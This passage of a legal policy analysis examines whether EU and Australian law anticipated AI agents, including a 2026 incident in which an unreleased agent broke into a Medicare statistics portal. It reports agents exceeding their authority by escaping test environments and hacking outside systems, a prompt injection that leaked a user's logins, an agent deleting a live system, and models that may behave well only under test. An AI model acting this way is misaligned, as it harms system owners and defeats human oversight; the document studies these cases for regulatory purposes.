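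Another researcher could repeat this search, and it does not depend on one lawyer's imagination. But every gap counts equally, so a misdirected insurance discount counts as much as a disputed definition of autonomous weapons. The coding also takes judgement. Gutierrez classed the problem with diagnostic programs that keep learning as new, although the Food and Drug Administration already required clinical trials, which were the wrong test for them. Someone else might call that a targeting problem, which would cut the share of new problems from 12 to 10 per cent.

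Of the four examples he gave Brookings, the medical one has held up best. In December 2022 Congress let manufacturers get advance approval for planned changes to a device's software, and two years later the FDA finished its guidance on seeking this approval for AI software. These steps narrowed a real gap before programs that relearn every day were common in hospitals.

The argument over autonomous weapons was also real, and it continues. The Defense Department revised its directive on these weapons in January 2023 but kept the core of its definition.

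His two examples about cars are harder to score. In March 2018, a month after his sample ended, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the employee behind the wheel, not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case raised the same question as his example of the drunk passenger in Colorado, which is whom to treat as the driver, but it differed in that her job was to watch the road. His other example was California's discount for safe drivers, but the driverless cars on the state's roads have so far belonged mostly to fleets. Even if private owners start buying them, an undeserved discount would be a very minor hazard.

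None of the four examples concerns a general-purpose model or an AI agent. No article in the sample could have discussed OpenAI's GPT models, because the first came out in June 2018. Articles could have discussed agents, since some scholars had already written about software that acts on its owner's behalf. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, for example, published *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* in 2011. But the software of the time could do little that would have made the subject urgent.

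Gutierrez also found that authors traced gaps to AI's applications more often than to its methods. That approach makes sense when each product has one application, but a general-purpose model has thousands. A reviewer who looks for gaps one application at a time may never ask who is responsible for the underlying model. His finding that American policy was "relatively well-suited" to AI therefore applied to AI as it existed in early 2018.

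### What the European Commission expected in 2020

The European Union's early gap analysis started from product law. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) came out in February with a white paper on AI policy, and also covered robots and connected devices. The Commission based its safety analysis on an evaluation of the EU's machinery law and its liability analysis on an evaluation of the EU's product liability law. It also consulted expert groups. It discussed only the key issues "identified so far".

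Within those limits, the Commission took autonomy seriously. Product law requires manufacturers to assess a product's risks before selling it. The Commission recognised that a product's behaviour might change after sale, taking it beyond the use its manufacturer had assessed, and suggested a new assessment when that happened. It also suggested requiring human oversight throughout a product's life. On liability, it noted that the 1985 directive left unclear whether software was a product, and that victims might struggle to prove what had gone wrong inside an opaque system.

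The EU later made some of these changes. A new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help victims prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025 when governments and Parliament could not agree.

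The weakest reasoning is in a note on the term "self-learning". The European Commission explained that the term mostly meant learning during training, and that AI machines were not yet required to keep learning once deployed. It concluded that, for the time being, autonomous behaviour did not mean that a product would perform tasks its developers had not foreseen. Three months later OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. People kept finding abilities in the trained model, such as writing code, that nobody had planned. The Commission had considered that a product might surprise its developers by learning after deployment, but had overlooked the possibility that it would already have unforeseen abilities when it went on sale.

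### From intended use to general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Providers of systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or marking exams, would have duties on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Chatbot providers would have to make sure users knew they were dealing with a machine. Most other software would face no new duties.

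Intended use is a sensible trigger for high-risk duties when a machine has one job, but it works badly for a model with many uses. Suppose a developer sells a model that customers use to write poems, sort job applications and answer questions about welfare benefits. The developer can say that it intended none of these uses specifically. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on the model does have an intended use, so the high-risk duties fall on that firm. It must vouch for the accuracy of a model it did not train and cannot inspect. This is the same kind of gap as in the lookout rule for drones, because the duty falls on someone who cannot carry it out.

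This problem could be seen without a forecast, because GPT-3 was already eleven months old when the proposal came out. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, raised general-purpose systems with the Commission in summer 2021, and national governments took them up that November. In their first draft, the governments mainly reassured developers that selling such a system would not, by itself, bring them under the law. A year later they wanted to extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. They agreed on that position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

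Parliament added rules for "foundation models" in June 2023. The final compromise set separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", which are currently identified mainly by the computing power used to train them. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a voluntary code of practice gives these developers detailed guidance on how to comply. The negotiators had noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT's release but mostly addressed it afterwards.

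The negotiators also changed the law's wording on autonomy. The 2021 proposal defined AI as software made with listed techniques and working towards "human-defined objectives". A lawyer could have argued that this excluded an agent that sets its own intermediate goals. The final definition has no list of techniques. It refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and "varying levels of autonomy", and covers most agents.

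One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, comes even closer to describing later events. It lists dangers that the most capable models might pose, including offensive cyber capabilities, the effects of tool use, models that copy themselves, and difficulty keeping models under human control. Legislators approved this text in the spring of 2024, when agents were still clumsy. The recital is a good warning about hazards but an incomplete gap analysis, because it does not identify which of the Act's own rules would fail if the hazards appeared.

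The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. Those for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were also due to begin in August 2026, but that June the Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval to delaying them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

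### Five problems with agents

Companies were already using AI agents to write software and run parts of their businesses when Gardhouse and colleagues published their review of the Act in March 2026. The review opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model manage an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for the drinks people wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Later versions did much better at Anthropic's offices. When the *Wall Street Journal* installed the same system at its headquarters, the agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

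The three lawyers started with hazards and then turned to the law, as Kolt had in his earlier article on rare, large-scale harms. They chose five problems that agents raise and checked how the Act and the code of practice deal with each. They then asked who would enforce the rules, how much the Act leaves to industry, and whether regulators have enough money and expertise.

They found that the Act applies to agents but often imposes few duties on them. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems used in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that books travel and pays invoices may belong to neither group. If it runs on one of the most capable models, the model's developer also has duties, but may know little about what the agent does in a customer's office.

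Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), two of those three authors, explain in a shorter article, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, where the Act's wording does not fit agents. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. But an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and no single allocation is correct. The robustness requirement suits agents better, but it mostly concerns technical backups and barely covers agents whose aims shift gradually over weeks of work.

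Under the Act, only model developers have to guard against criminals using their models. Companies that build agents have general cybersecurity duties, but the attacks the Act names are older ones, such as corrupting training data. Gardhouse and Oueslati think this leaves out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. In one incident, an agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent its user's login details to a stranger. The gap may be smaller than they suggest, because the Act also mentions inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake", and a lawyer could argue that this covers hidden instructions. If so, the problem is uncertainty, which official guidance could settle.

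The privacy problem is more fundamental, because the Act's data rules are based on the assumption that a developer collects a fixed set of data for a known purpose and can check it before the system goes live. An agent with access to someone's email, calendar and bank account gathers new data all day and carries it from one part of that person's life to another. The set is never complete, so the developer can never check all of it.

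The two authors make two complaints about equity. The first is that agents favour people who can afford good ones, and the Act deals with unequal access mostly through non-binding provisions. The second is that agents may make unfair decisions. The Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on people's rights, but not private employers who use AI in hiring. The first complaint is hardly a gap in a safety law, since few people would expect product rules to make a technology affordable. The second is a gap in the ordinary sense, and it would exist even if employers used software no more advanced than that of 2021.

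The last problem is oversight. The Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state. A factory robot is in a safe state when it stands still, but an agent that has sent a payment and signed a contract has no such state to return to. It may also act too quickly for a person to judge whether to stop it. The authors would put more weight on automatic logs and on software that detects unusual behaviour.

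Gardhouse and colleagues trace these faults to three assumptions the drafters made: that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each duty belongs to a clearly identified person or company. The vending machine shows how the second assumption can fail. An inspector who tested the improved agent at Anthropic's offices would have learned little about how it would behave among journalists trying to trick it.

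This careful review is weak evidence that gap analysis can look ahead, because most of its findings concern problems that had already appeared. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite, for example, a 13-hour regional outage at Amazon in December 2025 after its coding agent deleted a live system, which Amazon blamed on the permissions an employee had given the agent. The recital of 2024 mentions tool use and loss of control, so somebody had considered such risks, but legislators still wrote the articles on high-risk systems as if a stop button would be enough. Gardhouse and Oueslati therefore excuse the legislators too readily when they say that such risks could not have been considered because capable agents came after the drafting.

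They do look ahead in one part of their work, where they ask who should prevent harm that arises when several agents interact and no single output is dangerous. The code of practice recognises this kind of risk but gives no guidance on how to reduce it or whether model developers are responsible.

Most of the fixes that Gardhouse and Oueslati propose do not require a new statute. They want the technical standards for high-risk systems to cover agents explicitly, and they want guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The rules on accuracy, data and oversight have been delayed and will not bind anyone until December 2027 at the earliest, so good standards could close several of these gaps before companies have to comply.

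### The exemption for research and testing

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A separate clause exempts AI made solely for scientific research. Negotiators added both exemptions after the 2021 proposal to avoid burdening scientists. This was reasonable by analogy with most products. A prototype scanner in a locked laboratory cannot injure a patient in another city, and its maker can do most of the testing before the public comes near it.

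The exemption depends on the assumption that a product harms outsiders only after somebody supplies it to them, which drafters had little reason to doubt. But an agent being tested in a laboratory may be able to reach other organisations' computers from there. This is a new kind of capability under the trigger test.

Several people warned of this before the harm occurred. In April 2024, a month after the European Parliament voted for the AI Act, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argued in *Science* that an advanced agent might behave well because it recognised a test, so testing could not show that the most capable planning agents were safe. They wanted the law to control whether companies build such agents at all. In January 2025 METR, a Californian organisation that evaluates AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that thieves could steal an unreleased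 model, employees could misuse it, and the model itself might pursue aims its developers did not intend.

In *Future frontiers for research in law and AI* (July 2025), O'Keefe, Maas and Tay of the Institute for Law & AI identified a legal gap around companies' internal use of AI. They observed that most proposals for reducing large-scale risks from AI regulate it only once a company makes it available to outsiders. Few proposals dealt with use inside the company, which might also pose substantial risks. Their article is a research agenda, so it contains questions instead of draft rules. One question is how to supervise internal use while leaving developers room to explore what a model can do.

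This warning came about a year before the incidents of 2026 and was specific enough to start drafting legislation from. California legislators had already begun, and a state law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is the kind of process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend.

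The second gap O'Keefe and colleagues named in the same article is that nearly all proposals for regulating advanced AI apply to private companies. These proposals would need rethinking if a government built its own models. No government is known to have built a frontier model, so this gap counts as a false alarm for now, but that may well change.

### The incidents of 2026 and the argument over the Act

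In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the EU's AI rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that officials had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the questions covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

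Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events. Those who doubt it point to the exemption for research and testing, which seems to exclude an agent that was still being tested and had not been sold or put to use.

The first reply is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and someone else's live computer is a real-world setting. But the Act defines that phrase as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. On a literal reading, this exception applies to developers who plan such a test, but not to a company whose agent left a simulation by accident.

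The second reply is stronger. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Both companies already sell such models in Europe, and both signed the code of practice, which covers a model's whole life. Suppose a company sells Model A and is testing Model B. If B is a further version of A, the duties attached to A arguably extend to the tests on B. If B is a new model, the company can argue that the duties begin only when B goes on sale. The answer could depend on how much of A's training the engineers reused, which is unrelated to how dangerous the test was.

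Another recital suggests that a developer has not put a model on the market if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. This may not cover an unreleased model that writes most of the code for a company's next product, because the model is arguably essential to that product.

The Commission may soon have to decide whether the duties cover development. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that officials were studying the companies' answers, that formal investigations could open the same month, and that fines could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. If the Commission and the EU's courts decide that the duties cover development, the exemption will have been an uncertain rule that a ruling clarified. If the courts side with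 the companies, only an amendment can close the gap.

Other European laws offer the victims limited help. EU rules on computer crime require countries to punish intentional hacking, but it may be that no person intended these break-ins. The new product liability directive, which adopted much of what the Commission suggested in 2020, compensates only individuals, so it would not help Hugging Face. It also excuses a manufacturer that never put the product on the market or into service, a trigger that two separate laws share. A hacked company would have to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law and show that the developer ran the test carelessly. Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal that June, had no AI statute.

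## Australia: a 2025 stress test and a 2026 incident

Australia had no AI statute in 2026 partly because ministers had chosen to look for gaps first. Their January 2024 interim response to a consultation on safe and responsible AI focused on finding risks that existing law did not manage, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Is the Australian science system prepared for AI?*. That September they proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The science news service Scimex reported three options for enacting them: adding them to existing laws as needed, passing a framework law to adapt those laws together, or passing a new AI law for the whole economy. They classed the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk because nobody could foresee all their uses. In November a Senate committee recommended a dedicated AI law that would cover these models.

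### The pause and the National AI Plan

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission urged ministers to pause the guardrails until the gap analyses were complete. It estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to the Australian economy over ten years, and feared that new duties would reduce this gain while duplicating existing protections.

In a July 2025 review, the Therapeutic Goods Administration found medical device law largely suitable for AI. In October the Treasury reached a similar conclusion in its review of consumer law, though it wanted parts of the law clarified. According to Good Ancestors' *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, the Treasury had asked whether consumers' guarantees and remedies suited AI, and how manufacturers and suppliers should share liability.

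These were sensible questions, but each review could find gaps only near the issue that prompted it. Medical device law applies to software with a medical purpose, and consumer law applies to things people buy. An AI agent that breaks into a government website is not a medical device, and the government has not bought it, so officials could have completed many such reviews without considering this kind of break-in.

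The government dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, as Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* reported. The plan also included a new AI Safety Institute to monitor the technology, according to the University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025). In April 2026, ministers wrote in the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. The Medicare breach happened two months later.

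### The AI Legislation Stress Test

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns for AI law, published its own review, the AI Legislation Stress Test, on 19 August 2025, while the governing Labor Party was arguing about the guardrails. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, wanted lighter regulation, and his predecessor Ed Husic wanted a comprehensive law. Australians for AI Safety's press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), presented the stress test as the gap analysis that the government had asked for.

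The stress test was a scenario-based review, meaning that it started from described future events instead of a list of products, as the 2014 review of gene drives had. Good Ancestors asked 64 experts in AI, public policy, security and law about five threats:

- **Unreliable agent actions:** an agent pursues the right goal incompetently, for example by inventing the results of a security test.
- **Unauthorised agent actions:** an agent competently does something its user did not want or had no authority to permit.
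- **Open-weight misuse:** somebody removes the safeguards from a model whose parameters anyone can download.
- **Access to dangerous capabilities:** a model helps people carry out cyberattacks or build biological or chemical weapons.
- **Loss of control:** a laboratory can no longer control a model because the model has copied itself, improved itself or got past containment.

The method came from Britain's national risk assessment, in which officials use fixed scales to rate how likely a described event is and how much damage it would do. Good Ancestors asked experts to estimate the chance of "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years. Moderate harm began at about 9 deaths or $20 million of economic damage. For each higher level, the threshold rose roughly fivefold for deaths and tenfold for economic damage, up to "catastrophic", which meant more than 1,000 deaths or $20 billion.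 The experts also rated whether current government measures were adequate.

Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs ten days later, gives the results for each threat.

| Threat | Experts who called government measures inadequate | Experts who thought moderate or greater harm likely | Experts who expected at least 41 deaths or $200 million of damage if it happened |
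|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The experts thought the least likely threats would be the most severe. More than half expected a loss of control to be catastrophic if it happened, while only 9 per cent said the same of unauthorised agent actions.

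*AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), which the stress test team wrote for The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, puts the probability of harm from access to dangerous capabilities at 40 to 50 per cent, whereas the submission gives 33 per cent. Both can be right, because the submission's figure is the share of experts (about 21 of 64) who put the probability at 55 per cent or more, while the article's figure is the panel's median estimate of the probability itself. For loss of control, the two kinds of figure happen to be similar. Eighteen per cent of the experts thought harm likely, and the panel put its probability at 10 to 20 per cent.

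The publications also differ on whether the severity figures are totals or annual amounts. Damage of $2 billion a year would total $10 billion over the five years.

A larger problem is that the press release said experts had found "current laws" inadequate, when the survey had asked about government measures. An expert who thought the law was fine but that no agency had the staff to enforce it could also have answered "inadequate".

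In The Strategist, the authors compared loss of control to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequences. Britain's public risk register puts the chance of a pandemic in a similar range, at 5 to 25 per cent over five years. The world has had at least five pandemics since 1918, so British officials can check their estimate against history, but nobody can do that for loss of control.

The stress test's most useful finding was that no regulator was responsible for general-purpose models. Greg Sadler, its lead author, accepted that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft. He also thought developers should bear the risks that only they could manage, and compared the alternative to telling Australians to install their own airbags.

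### What the agent did in June 2026

In its submission, Good Ancestors illustrated unauthorised actions with an agent sent to gather market research that "breaks into confidential databases" to get it. Ten months after the stress test came out, an OpenAI agent did something very similar.

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a website that publishes statistics about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June,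 Australian time. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which was still the date in California.

The agent had found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. It retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. It also got into three other government systems that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

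OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after going back through billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

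The government therefore heard of the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently had no record of it for the first 54 days, but had one for the remaining 29.

### Why nobody could easily be charged

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that several Australian AI experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. The obvious offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, which carries up to two years in prison under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code. A prosecutor has to prove that a person caused the access (the *actus reus*, or guilty act), and that the person intended to cause it and knew it was unauthorised (the *mens rea*, or guilty mind).

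When a human hacker breaks into a server, the same person supplies both the act and the intention. An AI agent separates the two. It carries out the break-in, but it has no legal personality and cannot go to jail, as Patrick (2026) points out in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?*. The researcher who started the agent may have caused the access in some sense, but wanted only a report on medical spending. The Code can attribute an employee's intention to a company, but that does not help if no employee intended the access.

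Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowing that one run in a million might end in a break-in probably does not amount to intention. A prosecutor could argue instead that the company's culture tolerated such break-ins, because the Code lets courts consider corporate culture. Nobody appears to have tested that argument in a case involving an AI agent.

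This gap is like the missing commander in the drone example. Doubling the maximum sentence for unauthorised access would not make the offence easier to apply, because the offence requires a state of mind that nobody had.

Civil law has fewer gaps. The law firm Mallesons advises that Australian organisations will often be liable for what their agents do, for instance under contract, privacy and negligence law (Mallesons' *Agentic AI rogue agents real liability*). But a civil claim over the Medicare breach may still be hard to bring. Australia's new right to sue for serious invasions of privacy applies only if someone invaded an individual's privacy intentionally or recklessly, and the agent apparently saw no personal information. To sue for negligence, the government would have to prove loss, which might be little more than the cost of the clean-up.

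### The November response

Albanese had commissioned a rapid review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led it with several security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. On 10 November 2026 Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them.

The government at first withheld the report itself. In PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, officials wrote that such incidents "were warnings months ago and are a reality now". They found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but had not designed them to recognise an incident like this one. Staff were unsure whether the incident was new, so the wider government did not consider its implications early.

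The recommendations ask ministers to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases where an agent misbehaves with no attacker involved. Officials would also explore legal protections for developers who report incidents or near misses, so that companies have less reason to stay silent. Another recommendation is to encourage leading AI companies to do research in Australia, partly to give the government more leverage over them.

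Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". According to Bot Mutiny, the government is considering six duties for AI companies:

- keep models secure throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government of incidents quickly
- allow independent evaluation
- publish a safety framework
- respond as standards change

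The first of these duties would cover a model that a company has not released, which matters because the Medicare agent was internal.

A reporting deadline would have eliminated only part of the 83-day delay. If the law had required a report within three days of discovery, and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. Only better monitoring could have done that, so the duty to manage risks may matter more than the duty to report them.

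The eighth recommendation, on intent, is that officials consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation and a new "failure to prevent" offence. A developer would commit this offence if its model's conduct was harmful and it had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, defended the idea, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

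Australia already has an offence of this type. Since September 2024, a company has been guilty if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery. But that offence depends on an associate committing bribery, which requires intention. Drafters could not just replace the associate with an AI model, because the missing intention would cause the same problem again. The November proposal avoids this by referring to the model's harmful conduct instead of a crime.

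That wording would give a court two new questions to decide. The first is what counts as harm, given that Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach "minor". The second is which steps are reasonable for a company that does not know what its model can do. The standard for reasonable steps should become stricter over time, because a company that has already seen its agents break into websites would struggle to claim that it did not expect another break-in.

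When reporters asked Albanese whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, he did not answer directly. Bot Mutiny, again citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks executives should be criminally liable because AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027, and nobody has published a draft of the offence.

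### How closely the warning matched

The conduct in Good Ancestors' example matches the real case well. In both, an AI agent with an ordinary research task broke into a computer system to reach non-public information. Good Ancestors also identified the legal difficulty, writing in August 2025 that cybercrime offences "may struggle" when an agent separates the guilty act from the guilty mind. This warning was specific enough for a lawyer to draft from, so it counts as a correct prediction made ten months ahead.

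This prediction took little foresight, though, because agents were already on sale in August 2025 and OpenAI had seen a milder version of the same behaviour a year earlier. In September 2024 it reported that, when the target machine in a hacking exercise failed to start, its o1 model found a badly configured system on the test network and used it to get the answer another way. Good Ancestors itself cited experiments by Anthropic in which models disregarded instructions that conflicted with their goals. The reviewers were describing behaviour that had already appeared in laboratories and could be expected elsewhere.

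The submission's scenario also had a different culprit, a well-meaning user who gives an agent a lawful task and becomes an accidental cybercriminal. In the June incident, the agent belonged to its developer, which had not released it. The press release recommended an AI Act that would require developers to assess their models and add safeguards "before the models are deployed to the public". A law worded that way might not have covered an unreleased agent, a gap similar to the one left by the European Union's exemption for research and testing.

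The breach also does not confirm the survey's estimate of harm. The experts rated the chance of at least moderate harm, and nobody has suggested that the breach killed anyone or caused $20 million of damage. Their estimate covers the five years to August 2030, so it is too early to judge it.

The other four threats need scoring as well, because reviewers who name enough hazards will eventually be right about one.

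| Threat | Position in August 2025 | Later events | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | A coding agent had deleted a company's database in July | Further costly mistakes, some of them disputed | Observation, with no lead time |
| Unauthorised agent actions | Seen in tests | Breaches of the Medicare portal and Hugging Face | Hit on conduct; severity still open |
| Open-weight misuse | Criminals were already selling tools built on such models | No harm above the threshold established in Australia | Observation; severity still open |
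| Access to dangerous capabilities | Criminals were already using AI for hacking and extortion | No mass-casualty weapon attack traced to AI | Observation for hacking, provisional false alarm for weapons |
| Loss of control | Described, but not seen outside experiments | Agents have left test environments, but no lasting loss of control is known | Partial hit on containment, provisional false alarm for catastrophe |

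Four more cases that OpenAI disclosed in October add support for the second row. They involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI rated two of them "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). But three of the five threats were already happening, at least in part, when the experts answered. The stress test covered risks further in the future than the official reviews of medical devices and consumer law did, though mostly by months.

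The sponsor's interests are also relevant. Sadler runs Good Ancestors and is the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, which scored political parties at the 2025 election on whether they supported an AI Act (Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*). Experts who agree to help such an organisation may be more worried than their colleagues, so the 78 to 93 per cent figure could be too high. This bias would matter little for the example of the agent, because readers could judge its plausibility themselves.

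More importantly, a minister who learns from a survey that 80 per cent of experts consider government measures inadequate still does not know which section of a statute to amend. The authors did make some precise legal points, such as noting in The Strategist that the law on critical infrastructure covers AI infrastructure only if it serves the government or other critical infrastructure. But Good Ancestors wrote only one general sentence on agents and criminal intent in the submission. A lawyer with the Criminal Code and the market research example could have found the words "intends" and "knows" in an afternoon, without 64 experts or any estimate of probability.

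### Why no law followed in time

The guardrails proposal and the Senate committee had both identified general-purpose models as a problem, so it was already known that no one was responsible for them. But none of the main official reviews appears to have examined how computer offences would apply if an agent did something no one intended, and the reviews of medical devices and consumer law had no reason to.

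Officials were already paying attention to agents. On 29 July 2025, three weeks before the stress test, the industry department issued a report on the risks of systems with several agents, with guidance for organisations that use them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Industry, Science, and Resources issued report on risks*. The Gradient Institute, the department's contractor, wrote the AI Safety Institute's first publication, which dealt with agents that interact across organisations. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) covered that publication on 12 August 2026. By that day OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach, but the government did not yet know about it.

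Security officials mostly treated advanced AI as a way of making familiar attacks faster. They advised agencies to install security updates, replace old systems and prepare for incidents, as Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* summarises. Following this good advice might have prevented the breach, since a human hacker could have exploited the same flaw in the portal. But the advice could not determine who was responsible when no human was directing the intruder.

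Time was also short. A government that accepted the stress test on the day it came out would have had ten months to draft, consult on and pass a new offence before the break-in. Ministers had proposed the guardrails in September 2024 and were still arguing about them eleven months later. Even after the break-in, and with the prime minister's support, they do not expect to introduce a bill until 2027.

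The pause made that less likely, but a quicker, narrower response was still possible. The Productivity Commission wanted gap analyses finished, and one on computer crime could have started in August 2025 without any decision on the guardrails. A temporary duty to report incidents would also have been much cheaper than ten guardrails. Ministers instead had a survey from a campaign group that called for an entire AI Act, and advice from their own economic adviser to wait. They could easily see this as a choice between a large new law and none.

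## Writing law for capabilities nobody has named

Companies were already selling AI agents, so Good Ancestors could describe one that breaks into databases. For a capability nobody has described, reviewers need either a forecast or legal rules that work without one. Defenders of gap analysis think a review needs no forecast, because the gaps are already in the legal text. Nordmann and others doubt that forecasts of distant capabilities are good enough to act on.

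### How good the forecasts have been

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, as did the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they promised in six months generally took six to eighteen.

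Todd also scored his own forecasts. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

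Forecasters look better in a more systematic study. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 81% |
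| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were predicting only a year ahead, and they were unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Todd says he made errors because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. His forecasts improved once he stopped doing that.

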